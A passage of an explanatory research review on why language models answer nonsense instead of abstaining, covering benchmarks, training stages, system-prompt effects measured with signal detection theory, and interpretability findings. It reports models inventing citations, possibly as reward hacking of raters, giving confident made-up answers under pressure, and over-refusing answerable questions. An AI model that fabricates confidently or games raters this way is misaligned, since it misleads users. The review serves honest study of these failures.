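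Wei Xing, a university researcher, objects that companies have little commercial reason to change, because users want confident answers and working out whether an answer is reliable takes extra computation. This objection concerns whether anyone will adopt the remedy and doesn't challenge the diagnosis. It is easy to overstate, since Anthropic sells models that object to most of the nonsense in BullshitBench.

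As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state their scoring in the question, for example by telling the model that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated stakes rose, but not nearly enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered.

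Smaller models hardly responded to the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave the same kind of instruction to 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention but reduced it by 5.5 percentage points. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, the threshold again made almost no difference, so the models were responding to the explicit option to abstain rather than to the odds. However, nobody had trained them under such a rule, so Moon's result is weak evidence of what would happen if developers competed on benchmarks that used one (a later section covers training with penalties for wrong answers).

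The scoring argument also does little to explain why models differ enormously in how often they push back on nonsense, since all developers face much the same leaderboards. Following one model through its training helps show where these differences could come from.

### AbstentionBench

The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from AbstentionBench, a benchmark of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues built it after reviewing 82 question sets from the research literature. The questions fall into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, facts that may have changed since training, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent.

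The datasets also include answerable questions, which BullshitBench lacks. For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues paired ordinary problems with copies in which they deleted everything before the final question. A problem about someone's wages would become just "How much does she earn in a week?", without the hours or hourly rate, so a model that gives a number has invented the missing information.

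Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, using Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether each reply abstained. Its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. The judge's instructions include a label showing whether the question calls for abstention, which could bias it in doubtful cases. The researchers mainly measured the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, because the models seldom abstained on answerable ones. That share varied widely by dataset, from nearly all of one set of questions about unknowable things to almost none of the medical questions stripped of all information about the patient.

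### Supervised training

The Allen Institute for AI released a copy of its Tülu 3 model from each stage of post-training. Kirichenko and colleagues compared these copies with Llama 3.1, the pretrained model they were built on.

Instruction tuning can make a model say "I don't know" more often, even though nearly all its examples pair a request with a full answer. In most of the six groups in the Tülu results, the model abstained more after supervised training, and more again after preference training. The exception was missing context, where abstention dropped sharply during supervised training.

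Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few requests with missing context. The data did include examples from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with, including unanswerable questions and questions with false premises. The model seems to have learned to abstain on the kinds of question for which it saw examples of abstaining, and to answer other questions, as most of its examples did. AbstentionBench also uses questions from CoCoNot, so part of the improvement may come from test questions that closely resemble the training examples. To confirm that the shortage of examples with missing context caused the drop, someone would have to add more of them, retrain the model and see whether the drop disappears.

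Post-training can also make models more likely to give false citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to two sizes of Tülu 3 and to a similar model, OLMo 2, at each stage from pretraining onwards. A third of the questions were about real but obscure publications and court cases. For these, the estimated chance that a reply contained at least one false citation rose from 5% for the pretrained models to 57% for the finished ones. Most of the rise occurred during supervised training.

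The pretrained models were not being careful. The smaller one under Tülu 3 cited something in only 21% of its replies, compared with 62% after supervised training and 80% after preference training. A model that hardly ever cites can't invent many references. When Naboulsi's prompt asked for at least two citations, the share of replies with a false one rose from 34% to 74% for the post-trained models, while for the pretrained models it fell from 9% to 1%. Post-training had taught the models to supply what a request asks for, and they did so whether or not they had the knowledge. (Why models copy the form of their examples in this way is a matter for the section on labelled examples.)

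Supervised training thus made Tülu 3 better at questioning false premises but also more likely to invent sources. Both can happen because a request for sources on a real subject doesn't resemble any of the cases in which the model had learned to withhold an answer.

### Raters who prefer full answers

Preference training could strengthen a model's tendency to answer if raters favour full, confident replies. Suppose someone asks when an obscure village was founded, and one reply gives a year while the other says "I don't know". A rater who doesn't look up the year may pick the first reply because it seems more helpful. Training on that choice makes such replies more likely, even if the year is wrong. Developers often train a second model to predict raters' choices and score replies in their place, and this model would also learn to give such replies higher scores.

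*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that human raters "often prefer confident, fluent answers", but it repeats this claim from earlier work and doesn't measure it. In WildBench, the one benchmark of the ten that gives partial credit for uncertainty, the rater is a model. Its instructions are to give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues point out that an honest "I don't know" may therefore score below a partly invented answer.

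To see what happens when raters don't check citations, Naboulsi trained an artificial rater only on the citations' surface features, not on whether the cited work existed. It scored the post-trained models' replies higher than the pretrained models' 86% of the time, and further analysis showed that it mainly rewarded the number of citations. A rater who doesn't check citations would therefore reward the behaviour Naboulsi observed. However, Naboulsi considers it unproven that such rewards caused the behaviour, since plain instruction-following would produce the same pattern.

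None of this measures how often people prefer a wrong guess to an honest "I don't know", which would settle how much raters contribute. The effects of preference training on finished models are mixed. Moon compared models before and after preference training in four open training recipes, including Tülu 3's, and measured how far their confidence on multiple-choice questions exceeded their accuracy. This overconfidence grew in all four, by 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy stayed almost unchanged. But in Tülu 3, preference training also increased abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question.

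Moon also found that rescaling all of a model's probabilities by a single number removed most of the overconfidence that preference training had added. The probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as they had before that training.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

Tülu 3's last stage was reinforcement learning on math problems and on instructions that a program can check. The problems all have answers and only correct results earn a reward, so "I don't know" never does. The scoring argument therefore applies to training as well as to the choice between finished models. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention fell during this stage, after rising in most groups during the previous two.

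They then compared two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Each pair had the same size and pretraining. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they were also worse at abstaining on mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on. However, s1.1 answered more of the answerable problems correctly, so its training had worked as intended.

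Letting s1.1 reason for longer did not make it better at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off its reasoning at lengths between 512 and 4,096 tokens. With more tokens, accuracy rose, but abstention stayed flat on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and fell on another. DeepSeek's model showed the same trend. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. A model might note that a quantity was missing, assume a value for it, and finish with a definite number. When the judge could read the reasoning too, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but it also counted more abstentions on questions that had answers. Those extra abstentions arose partly because s1.1's training encourages it to write "Wait" and question itself, even when nothing is wrong with the question.

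Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for definite answers are the cause. That may be right for Tülu 3, but these two reasoning models learned mainly by imitating worked solutions from stronger models, without reinforcement learning. They could have picked up the habit from solutions that always end in an answer, much as Tülu 3 seems to have done in supervised training. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared supervised training, reinforcement learning and a form of distillation on reasoning models. Of the three, reinforcement learning gave the most useful confidence signals once the reasoning was complete. The study used these signals to choose between answers and did not test abstention, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not necessarily destroy a model's information about its own reliability. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention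 in both reasoning and ordinary models, as the next section explains.

### Newer reasoning models

The 24% figure comes from two models that are now old. Results from 2026 suggest that reasoning models differ widely in how readily they abstain. These shares are calculated from the scores that Kalai and colleagues reported for plain SimpleQA questions in February 2026, and rounding could shift the shares of wrong answers and unanswered questions by about a percentage point.

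| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly and almost never abstained. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about half of the questions it didn't get right, and GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, on three quarters. Training a model to reason evidently doesn't have to stop it from abstaining. Greater knowledge doesn't bring more abstention either. According to the blog Live in the Future, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions on its knowledge benchmark correctly, a record at the time, and gave wrong answers to 86% of the rest.

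SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, though, and AbstentionBench asks mostly about things that have no definite answer. The closest recent evidence on nonsense comes from the BullshitBench comparisons in the previous section, where more reasoning had no consistent effect. Those comparisons varied how much a finished model reasoned, while Kirichenko and colleagues compared models before and after reasoning training. The BullshitBench results don't show whether that training still makes newer models abstain less, but they make it unlikely that longer reasoning is harmful in itself.

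## What the wording of the system prompt changes

There is little evidence that models answer nonsense because their system prompt tells them to be helpful. "You are a helpful assistant" is a common opening for a system prompt, but there appears to be no published experiment that adds or removes only that phrase and measures abstention. Models with the phrase in their prompt can still abstain on nine questions out of ten, and different models with the same prompt behave very differently.

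The wordings known to have large effects explicitly invite the model to abstain or forbid it from doing so. Even these mostly change how cautious a model is overall, and do much less to help it recognize which questions it shouldn't answer.

### The helpful assistant

Different wordings in a system prompt may work differently. "You are a helpful assistant" only describes a role. "Answer the user's request directly" tells the model to answer. "If you aren't sure, reply 'I don't know'" permits the model to abstain, or even orders it to. A single prompt can contain all of these, so replacing one whole prompt with another doesn't show which sentence made the difference.

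To find out what the bare phrase does, a researcher would have to ask a model the same answerable and unanswerable questions with and without it, and change nothing else. They would also have to check that the model's software doesn't insert the phrase by default. Zheng and colleagues tested personas in system prompts in 2024, but they measured accuracy, which doesn't show how often a model abstains.

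An experiment by Moon is more informative, although it had a different purpose. Every model had the system message "You are a helpful assistant", yet adding one line that offered the option to abstain brought abstention to 91%, as the previous section described. This system message may still make models somewhat more likely to answer, but it doesn't stop them from abstaining.

In Moon's results, abstention also depended heavily on the model. Without the added line, and with a stated threshold of 75%, the OLMo 3 versions abstained on 48% to 70% of the questions and the Tülu 3 versions on 5% to 6%, even though the system message and the questions were identical.

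### Sensitivity and criterion

A new system prompt could make a model abstain more often either by helping it recognize questions it shouldn't answer or by making it more cautious about everything. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these two effects.

We can model each input as giving the model some amount of evidence that it should abstain. Inputs that call for abstention give more evidence on average than those that don't, but the two groups overlap. The model abstains whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The criterion, written $c$, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages.

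Two rates are enough to calculate both. Let $H$ be the abstention rate on inputs that call for abstention and $F$ the rate on inputs that do not. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2},$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, $z$ is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A $d'$ of 0 means that the model abstains equally often on both kinds of input. A lower $c$ means that it needs less evidence before it abstains.

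Suppose a model abstains on 80% of nonsense questions and 20% of ordinary ones. Since $z(0.80) = 0.84$ and $z(0.20) = -0.84$, its $d'$ is 1.68 and its $c$ is 0. A new system prompt raises the two rates to 90% and 34%. Now $z(0.90) = 1.28$ and $z(0.34) = -0.41$, so $d'$ is 1.69 and $c$ is −0.43. The model now abstains on more of the nonsense questions, but it is no better at telling them from ordinary ones.

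| Situation | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| New prompt, more caution | 90% | 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 |
| New prompt, better recognition | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

A developer who tested only nonsense questions would see the same improvement in the second and third rows.

The formulas also give $d'$ and $c$ for the four imaginary models in the first section. Model A, which abstained on 90% of invented terms and 80% of ordinary questions, has a $d'$ of 0.44 and a $c$ of −1.06. Model B, which abstained on 70% and 4%, has a $d'$ of 2.28 and a $c$ of 0.61. Model C always abstained and Model D never did, and $z$ is infinite for rates of 100% and 0%. Researchers often avoid this problem by adding 0.5 to the number of abstentions and 1 to the number of questions. With that correction, C and D both have a $d'$ of 0.

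The theory assumes that a push towards one response moves the criterion and leaves sensitivity unchanged. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this in language models and found it roughly true. Sensitivity ($d'$) changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where no response rate was at an extreme, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and sensitivity in three. Small differences in $d'$ between two prompts therefore don't mean much.

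### An experiment with 72 system prompts

The most direct evidence about what system prompts change comes from research on safety refusals. For *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering, refusing, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family had prompts at three levels of clarity. The vague ones only named the priority, the explicit ones gave conditions for applying it, and the clearest also included a fallback rule for uncertain cases.

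Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under every prompt. They calculated $d'$ and $c$ from $H$, the refusal rate on unsafe requests, and $F$, the refusal rate on safe ones.

All 13 models refused more readily under the "refuse" prompts than under the "answer" prompts. The average criterion was 0.30 under the "refuse" prompts and 0.55 under the "answer" prompts. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, roughly the average in this experiment, a criterion of 0.30 means refusing about 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones. At 0.55, the model refuses about 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones.

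Sensitivity changed much less, from 2.46 under the answer prompts to 2.25 under the prompts about evidence. Most other differences between families were too small to distinguish from chance, and their direction varied from model to model.

Clearer instructions had a similar effect. The average criterion fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.44 with explicit ones and 0.36 with explicit ones that included a fallback rule, while $d'$ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. A developer who spells out when to refuse should expect more refusals of safe requests too.

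A system prompt can shift a model's readiness to refuse, but that readiness depends mostly on the model. After allowing for the other factors, differences between models accounted for 94% of the remaining variation in the criterion, which measures readiness to refuse, and differences between prompt families accounted for 29%. For sensitivity, the figures were 91% and 8%.

These results concern safety refusals, so they are only indirect evidence about abstention. The three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each received only 28 to 30 requests, compared with 850 for the ten open models. A small model labelled the replies, and a human rater who checked 105 of them agreed with the final labels on 72. Among the ten open models alone, the criterion still changed more than sensitivity did, so the frontier models' small samples don't explain the pattern.

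The answer prompts also don't isolate the effect of casting a model as helpful. One of them, "Be directly helpful and answer the user's request when possible", combines helpfulness with an instruction to answer. The main analysis left out the condition without a system prompt, so it can't show whether the answer prompts made models refuse less than they would have with no system prompt.

### From refusals to unanswerable questions

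No one seems to have compared system prompts in this way on unanswerable questions. The closest analysis, in *AgentAbstain* (2026), compares models instead. It tests agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, and includes tasks on which the agent should hold back. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, the ability to recognize when not to act hardly changed ($d'$ went from 1.27 to 1.32), but the newer model was readier to act ($c$ rose from 0.49 to 0.76). Anthropic's models leaned little either way ($c$ was near zero), while Google's leaned strongly towards acting.

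Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found similar contrasts in decisions about whether to use a tool. On one benchmark, two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64). But Gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi used it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have.

Dong and colleagues also asked models whether a given tool would help in a simple physical situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room. Most models agreed too rarely, and nearly all of those tested with five rewordings of the question still did. Of two Mistral Small releases with the same number of parameters, one agreed too rarely and the other too often. These results fit those of Gupta and Tanwisuth. Each model has its own default criterion, which depends on more than its size.

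Some experiments on abstention prompts show the same trade-off without calculating $d'$. In one, *Dr. No* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using a system prompt that included "Do not guess or hallucinate an answer." On one benchmark, accuracy rose substantially on unanswerable questions but collapsed on answerable ones. On another, the average score improved, though apparently because the models became more cautious on all questions.

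*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on questions about time. Adding what the paper calls negative examples to the prompt increased both correct and mistaken abstentions.

### Inviting a model to abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt for AbstentionBench that combines instructions to be helpful with instructions to abstain. It opens with "You are a helpful assistant" and closes with "But first and foremost, you are a helpful assistant." The instructions in between are to reply "I don't know" if there isn't enough evidence for an answer, and to ask for clarification if a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a mistake.

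Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more with this prompt. The prompt twice describes the model as helpful, but this did not cancel the instruction to abstain. The prompt also covers the date of the model's knowledge, stereotyping and several other matters, so the experiment can't show which sentences caused the increase.

Kirichenko and colleagues found no significant loss of precision, which is the share of a model's abstentions that fall on questions calling for them. But this doesn't show that sensitivity improved. Suppose a prompt raises abstention from 66% to 80% on unanswerable questions and from 1% to 3% on answerable ones. In a test with equal numbers of both, precision falls only from 98.5% to 96.4%, even though false abstention triples and sensitivity stays at about 2.7. Most models in AbstentionBench started with precision close to 100%, so a shift in the criterion could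 have produced most or all of the gain.

Another reason for caution is that the system prompt asks for much the same kinds of reply that the grader counts as abstentions, because Kirichenko and colleagues adapted both the prompt and the grader's instructions from the same earlier work. They consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

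*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (De and Pavuluri, 2026) tested what happens when a prompt no longer gives explicit permission to abstain. The study used recordings of people who held one hand in cold or warm water while reading neutral sentences aloud, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks." Seven models received a transcript of one sentence at a time and had to rate the speaker's pain from 1 to 10.

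The right response was to abstain, because the words had nothing to do with the pain. To check this, De and Pavuluri trained a simple classifier to detect pain. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.62 from the sound of the voice and 0.49 from the words.

When the prompt described abstaining as "fully acceptable and often correct", Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of the transcripts, compared with 58% for a bare version of the task. The other six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, abstained on 97% to 100% with every version. When speakers stated their pain aloud, every model extracted the right number at least 94% of the time, so the models weren't abstaining on everything.

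De and Pavuluri's bare version removed the encouragement to abstain, but it still asked for a reply in a fixed format that included a field called "abstain". Since Moon found that naming the option can make a very large difference, the six steady models might abstain less in an ordinary chat. Naming the option can also lead models to abstain on questions they would have answered correctly. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports this for true-or-false questions with an added "Unknown" (a later section covers this problem).

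### Ruling abstention out

An instruction to answer can have a large effect in the other direction. As described in the previous section, telling GPT-5-mini to make its best guess cut the share of questions it left unanswered from 63% to under 2%. De and Pavuluri tested a similar instruction on 51 transcripts that contained no answer. They wrote in the prompt that a physician needed a pain rating immediately and that "Refusing or abstaining is not an option in this workflow". They tried three wordings of this message.

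| Model | Abstention without pressure | Average abstention under pressure | Range across wordings | Confident invented ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97% | 92–100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 96% | 90–100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 72% | 29–100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 59% | 14–92% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 57% | 18–100% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 37% | 29–45% | 53% |
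| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 15% | 0–45% | 76% |

The last column shows how often a model gave a rating with a stated confidence of at least 0.7. GPT-5.2 often gave a rating, but with an average confidence of only 0.27. Marking a number as a guess is reasonable when the developer forbids abstention. Llama and Gemini did far worse because they usually presented their guesses with confidence. In one case, a model responded to the words "10 inches" by rating the speaker's pain at 10, with a confidence of 1.0.

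Six of the seven models behaved almost identically under a friendly prompt, so this was a poor guide to how they would respond to a demanding one.

The ranges matter as much as the averages, because an experiment with a single wording could have found either a collapse in abstention or no effect at all. GPT-5.2 abstained on 18% of the transcripts under one wording and 100% under another, although both were meant to convey the same message. Any future test of "You are a helpful assistant" would need several paraphrases before we could conclude much from it about helpfulness in general.

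### Announcing what an answer is worth

A prompt can describe the consequences of answering and abstaining and let the model decide which to do. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that required the model to state its confidence in its answer. The prompt also gave payoffs of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and listed five principles, including "Do not make assumptions without evidence."

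Zong and colleagues tested the prompt on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. All the questions have answers, so the test covered unfamiliar inputs but not nonsense. Whenever a model abstained, they asked for its best guess to see whether the model would have answered wrongly.

For comparison, the models were asked the questions with no extra instructions, and then with a plain instruction to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. With the plain instruction, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions, which made it useless because it abstained on almost every question it could have answered correctly. GPT-5 mini answered 29% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70%.

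We can calculate $d'$ and $c$ from the published rates. $H$ is the abstention rate on questions the model would have got wrong, and $F$ is the rate on those it would have got right.

| Model and prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were right | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no extra instructions | 97% | 47% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" instruction | 29% | 78% | 1.1 | −0.6 |
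| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56% | 65% | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, "I don't know" instruction | 70% | 68% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 71% | 68% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, no extra instructions | 96% | 32% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 45% | 49% | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Gemini without extra instructions abstained on almost nothing, and Llama with the "I don't know" instruction abstained on almost everything. The table leaves out both because $d'$ is meaningless at such extreme rates.

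The plain instruction lowered GPT-5 mini's criterion by 2.7 and raised its sensitivity by only about 0.2, so most of the change was in caution, as with safety refusals. The criterion shifted by about ten times the difference between the "answer" and "refuse" prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, although the two tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

I-CALM did somewhat better than the plain instruction. Gemini answered almost the same share of questions under both, but its sensitivity was about 0.3 higher with I-CALM. A good prompt may therefore help a model choose when to abstain, at least a little. Some of the difference could come from how sensitivity is measured, because forced guesses determine which questions the model "would have got wrong", and those guesses can vary between prompts.

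Without extra instructions, GPT-5 mini abstained on only 3% of the questions here, far less often than on SimpleQA. The questions and prompt format both differed, so results without extra instructions don't provide a single natural baseline.

Removing elements of the system prompt one at a time showed how each affected GPT-5 mini. Without the payoffs, the model answered 76% of the questions instead of 56%, and more of its answers were wrong. Removing the principles had a similar but smaller effect. Without the request for a confidence figure, the model answered only 25% of the questions, and its abstentions were less well targeted. Having to state its confidence seems to have kept it from abstaining too broadly.

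Developers could also ignore the model's own decision about whether to answer and show only the answers with the highest stated confidence. Zong and colleagues compared this method with I-CALM at the same number of answers. They scored each method by the share of would-be wrong answers it withheld minus the share of would-be right answers it withheld. I-CALM scored 28.7% higher on average. It scored about 78% higher for Llama and 16% higher for Gemini, but 8% lower for GPT-5 mini.

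### Do models follow the payoffs?

The models responded to the announced payoffs but did not follow them. The payoffs set the confidence threshold for answering at 70%, because an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, the same as abstaining. A model that estimated its confidence accurately and kept to this threshold would be right on more than 70% of the questions it answered. Under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini was right on 65%, Gemini on 68% and Llama on 49%, so all three would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

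GPT-5 mini would have passed that test with the plain "I don't know" instruction, since 78% of the answers it gave under that instruction were right. The instruction stated no payoffs, and the model just abstained much more often.

One possible reason is that models lack a reliable estimate of how likely they are to be right. Moon tested this by giving models a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct, and a threshold for answering, then asking whether to give the answer or abstain.

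Moon scored the models' response to the threshold on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. The 12 small models averaged 0.04. They only had to compare two numbers, so uncertainty about their own knowledge can't explain that failure.

Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining had much more influence than the penalty for a wrong answer. Moon suggests that models may respond to whether a prompt rewards abstaining at all, but very little to the size of the reward, which would reconcile this finding with the weak response to thresholds.

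Larger models can adjust to stated risks in simpler tasks. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium to sort sentences into two classes, such as positive and negative. When the prompt described one of the two answers as high-risk, all three models shifted their criterion for choosing between the answers in a direction consistent with that risk. The models couldn't abstain, so the experiment doesn't show that they would decline to answer a question they couldn't answer. It does suggest that the near-total indifference Moon found in small models doesn't apply to all language models.

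## What happens inside the model when it answers or abstains

A model that describes an invented disease may have failed to detect that the name was unfamiliar, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. Studies of models' internals have found evidence of both. Models usually process unknown names differently from known ones, but the difference doesn't always change the reply. False premises made of familiar parts often produce only a weak internal signal.

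These traces appear in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for every token at each layer. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and known and unknown names, for example, often separate along one direction in that space. The model may not use that direction, so researchers also shift the activations along it while the model runs, which is called steering, and check whether the reply changes. Both steps require access to the activations, so most of the evidence comes from open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

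### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the model's activations into many simpler signals. One signal was active almost only on known names, such as Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and another almost only on unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Both signals separated known from unknown names in all four categories.

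Next, they asked the chat version of the model about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name signal made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma decline almost every question, while removing it made the model decline far less often. The removal is better evidence that the model normally relies on this signal, because the strengthening was extreme, about twice the normal size of the activations. Results for a larger Gemma and for Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

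The unknown-name signal also affects how the model recalls facts. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and some fetch facts about a name, such as the sport a player plays. These heads gave less attention to unknown names than to known ones. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the signal on a known name, the heads gave less attention to that name too.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024). They approximated part of the model with 30 million "features", most of which respond to a recognizable concept, and traced which features influenced the reply. They then tested their conclusions by changing those features in the original model. They found that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in any conversation between a user and the assistant,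 and that the question determines whether these features stay active.

When Claude is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the name activates features for known names and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude replies "Basketball".

If the question is about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to Claude, nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further, and Claude replies that it can't find a record of a sports figure by that name. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the known-answer features, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

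The mechanism misfires when a name is familiar but the facts are missing. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active and partly suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the known-name features down far enough, Claude abstained. It also abstained, without any intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

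Recognizing a name therefore seems to be a rough substitute for knowing the particular fact. This may be why names like "hemophilia lymphoma" misled models more often than single made-up words did. Two familiar words could activate the known-name features even when their combination means nothing, but no one appears to have traced this inside a model.

The circuit that Lindsey and colleagues describe is only part of the mechanism. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude abstain when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and most interventions had to be very strong to have an effect. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

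### What fine-tuning adds

When its input isn't formatted as a conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku behaves much like a model that has only been pretrained. It continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but abstained when asked in a conversation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes declining to answer as Claude's default behaviour, but developers trained that default into the assistant.

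The ability to recognize names seems to come from pretraining. Ferrando and colleagues found their signals with a tool trained on the base version of Gemma 2, which has had no instruction tuning, and the same signals controlled abstention in the chat version. The simplest explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to distinguish names it has facts about from names it doesn't, and fine-tuning then links this distinction to replies such as "I don't know".

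That connection can be incomplete. Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma 2 directly whether it was sure it knew a particular player or film. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering with the known-name and unknown-name signals shifted this answer only slightly.

### How much models notice

Ferrando and colleagues also examined questions that a chat version of Gemma did answer. Before the answer began, one signal tended to be stronger when the answer would turn out to be wrong. The same signal responds to ordinary phrases about missing information, such as a statement in a news report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation.

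The signal had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen item of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen item of the other kind. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. The signal therefore carried some information that Gemma was about to make a mistake, but Gemma answered anyway.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, sorted questions into answerable ones that a model got right, answerable ones that it got wrong, and unanswerable ones. In five models, confidence in the answer, measured from token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones but was about as high for unanswerable questions as for wrong answers. A direction in the activations separated unanswerable questions from the rest but hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A single cutoff on confidence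 will therefore do a poor job of catching both unfamiliar and nonsense inputs.

Wagner measured how well several signals identified unanswerable questions in SelfAware, a standard benchmark, and false premises in CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum. These are the AUROC ranges across the five models:

| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
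| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| The question's words alone, without a model | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Activations | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

Much of the seemingly near-perfect detection on SelfAware comes from the questions' wording. Many of its unanswerable questions are philosophical, so a program that checks only which words occur can identify most of them. In CREPE, questions with and without false premises come from the same people and look alike, and the internal signal that distinguishes them is only moderate. So when a model accepts an ordinary false premise, it has often failed to detect it.

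Invented names are easier to detect. Wagner found that in Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the five models, confidence alone separated questions about made-up countries from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 0.90.

Even the moderate signal in CREPE contains information that doesn't show up in the model's reply. When Wagner instructed a model to check premises, the model challenged sound and false premises alike. When Wagner gave the same instruction only where the activations indicated a problem, the share of challenges that were justified tripled.

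### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

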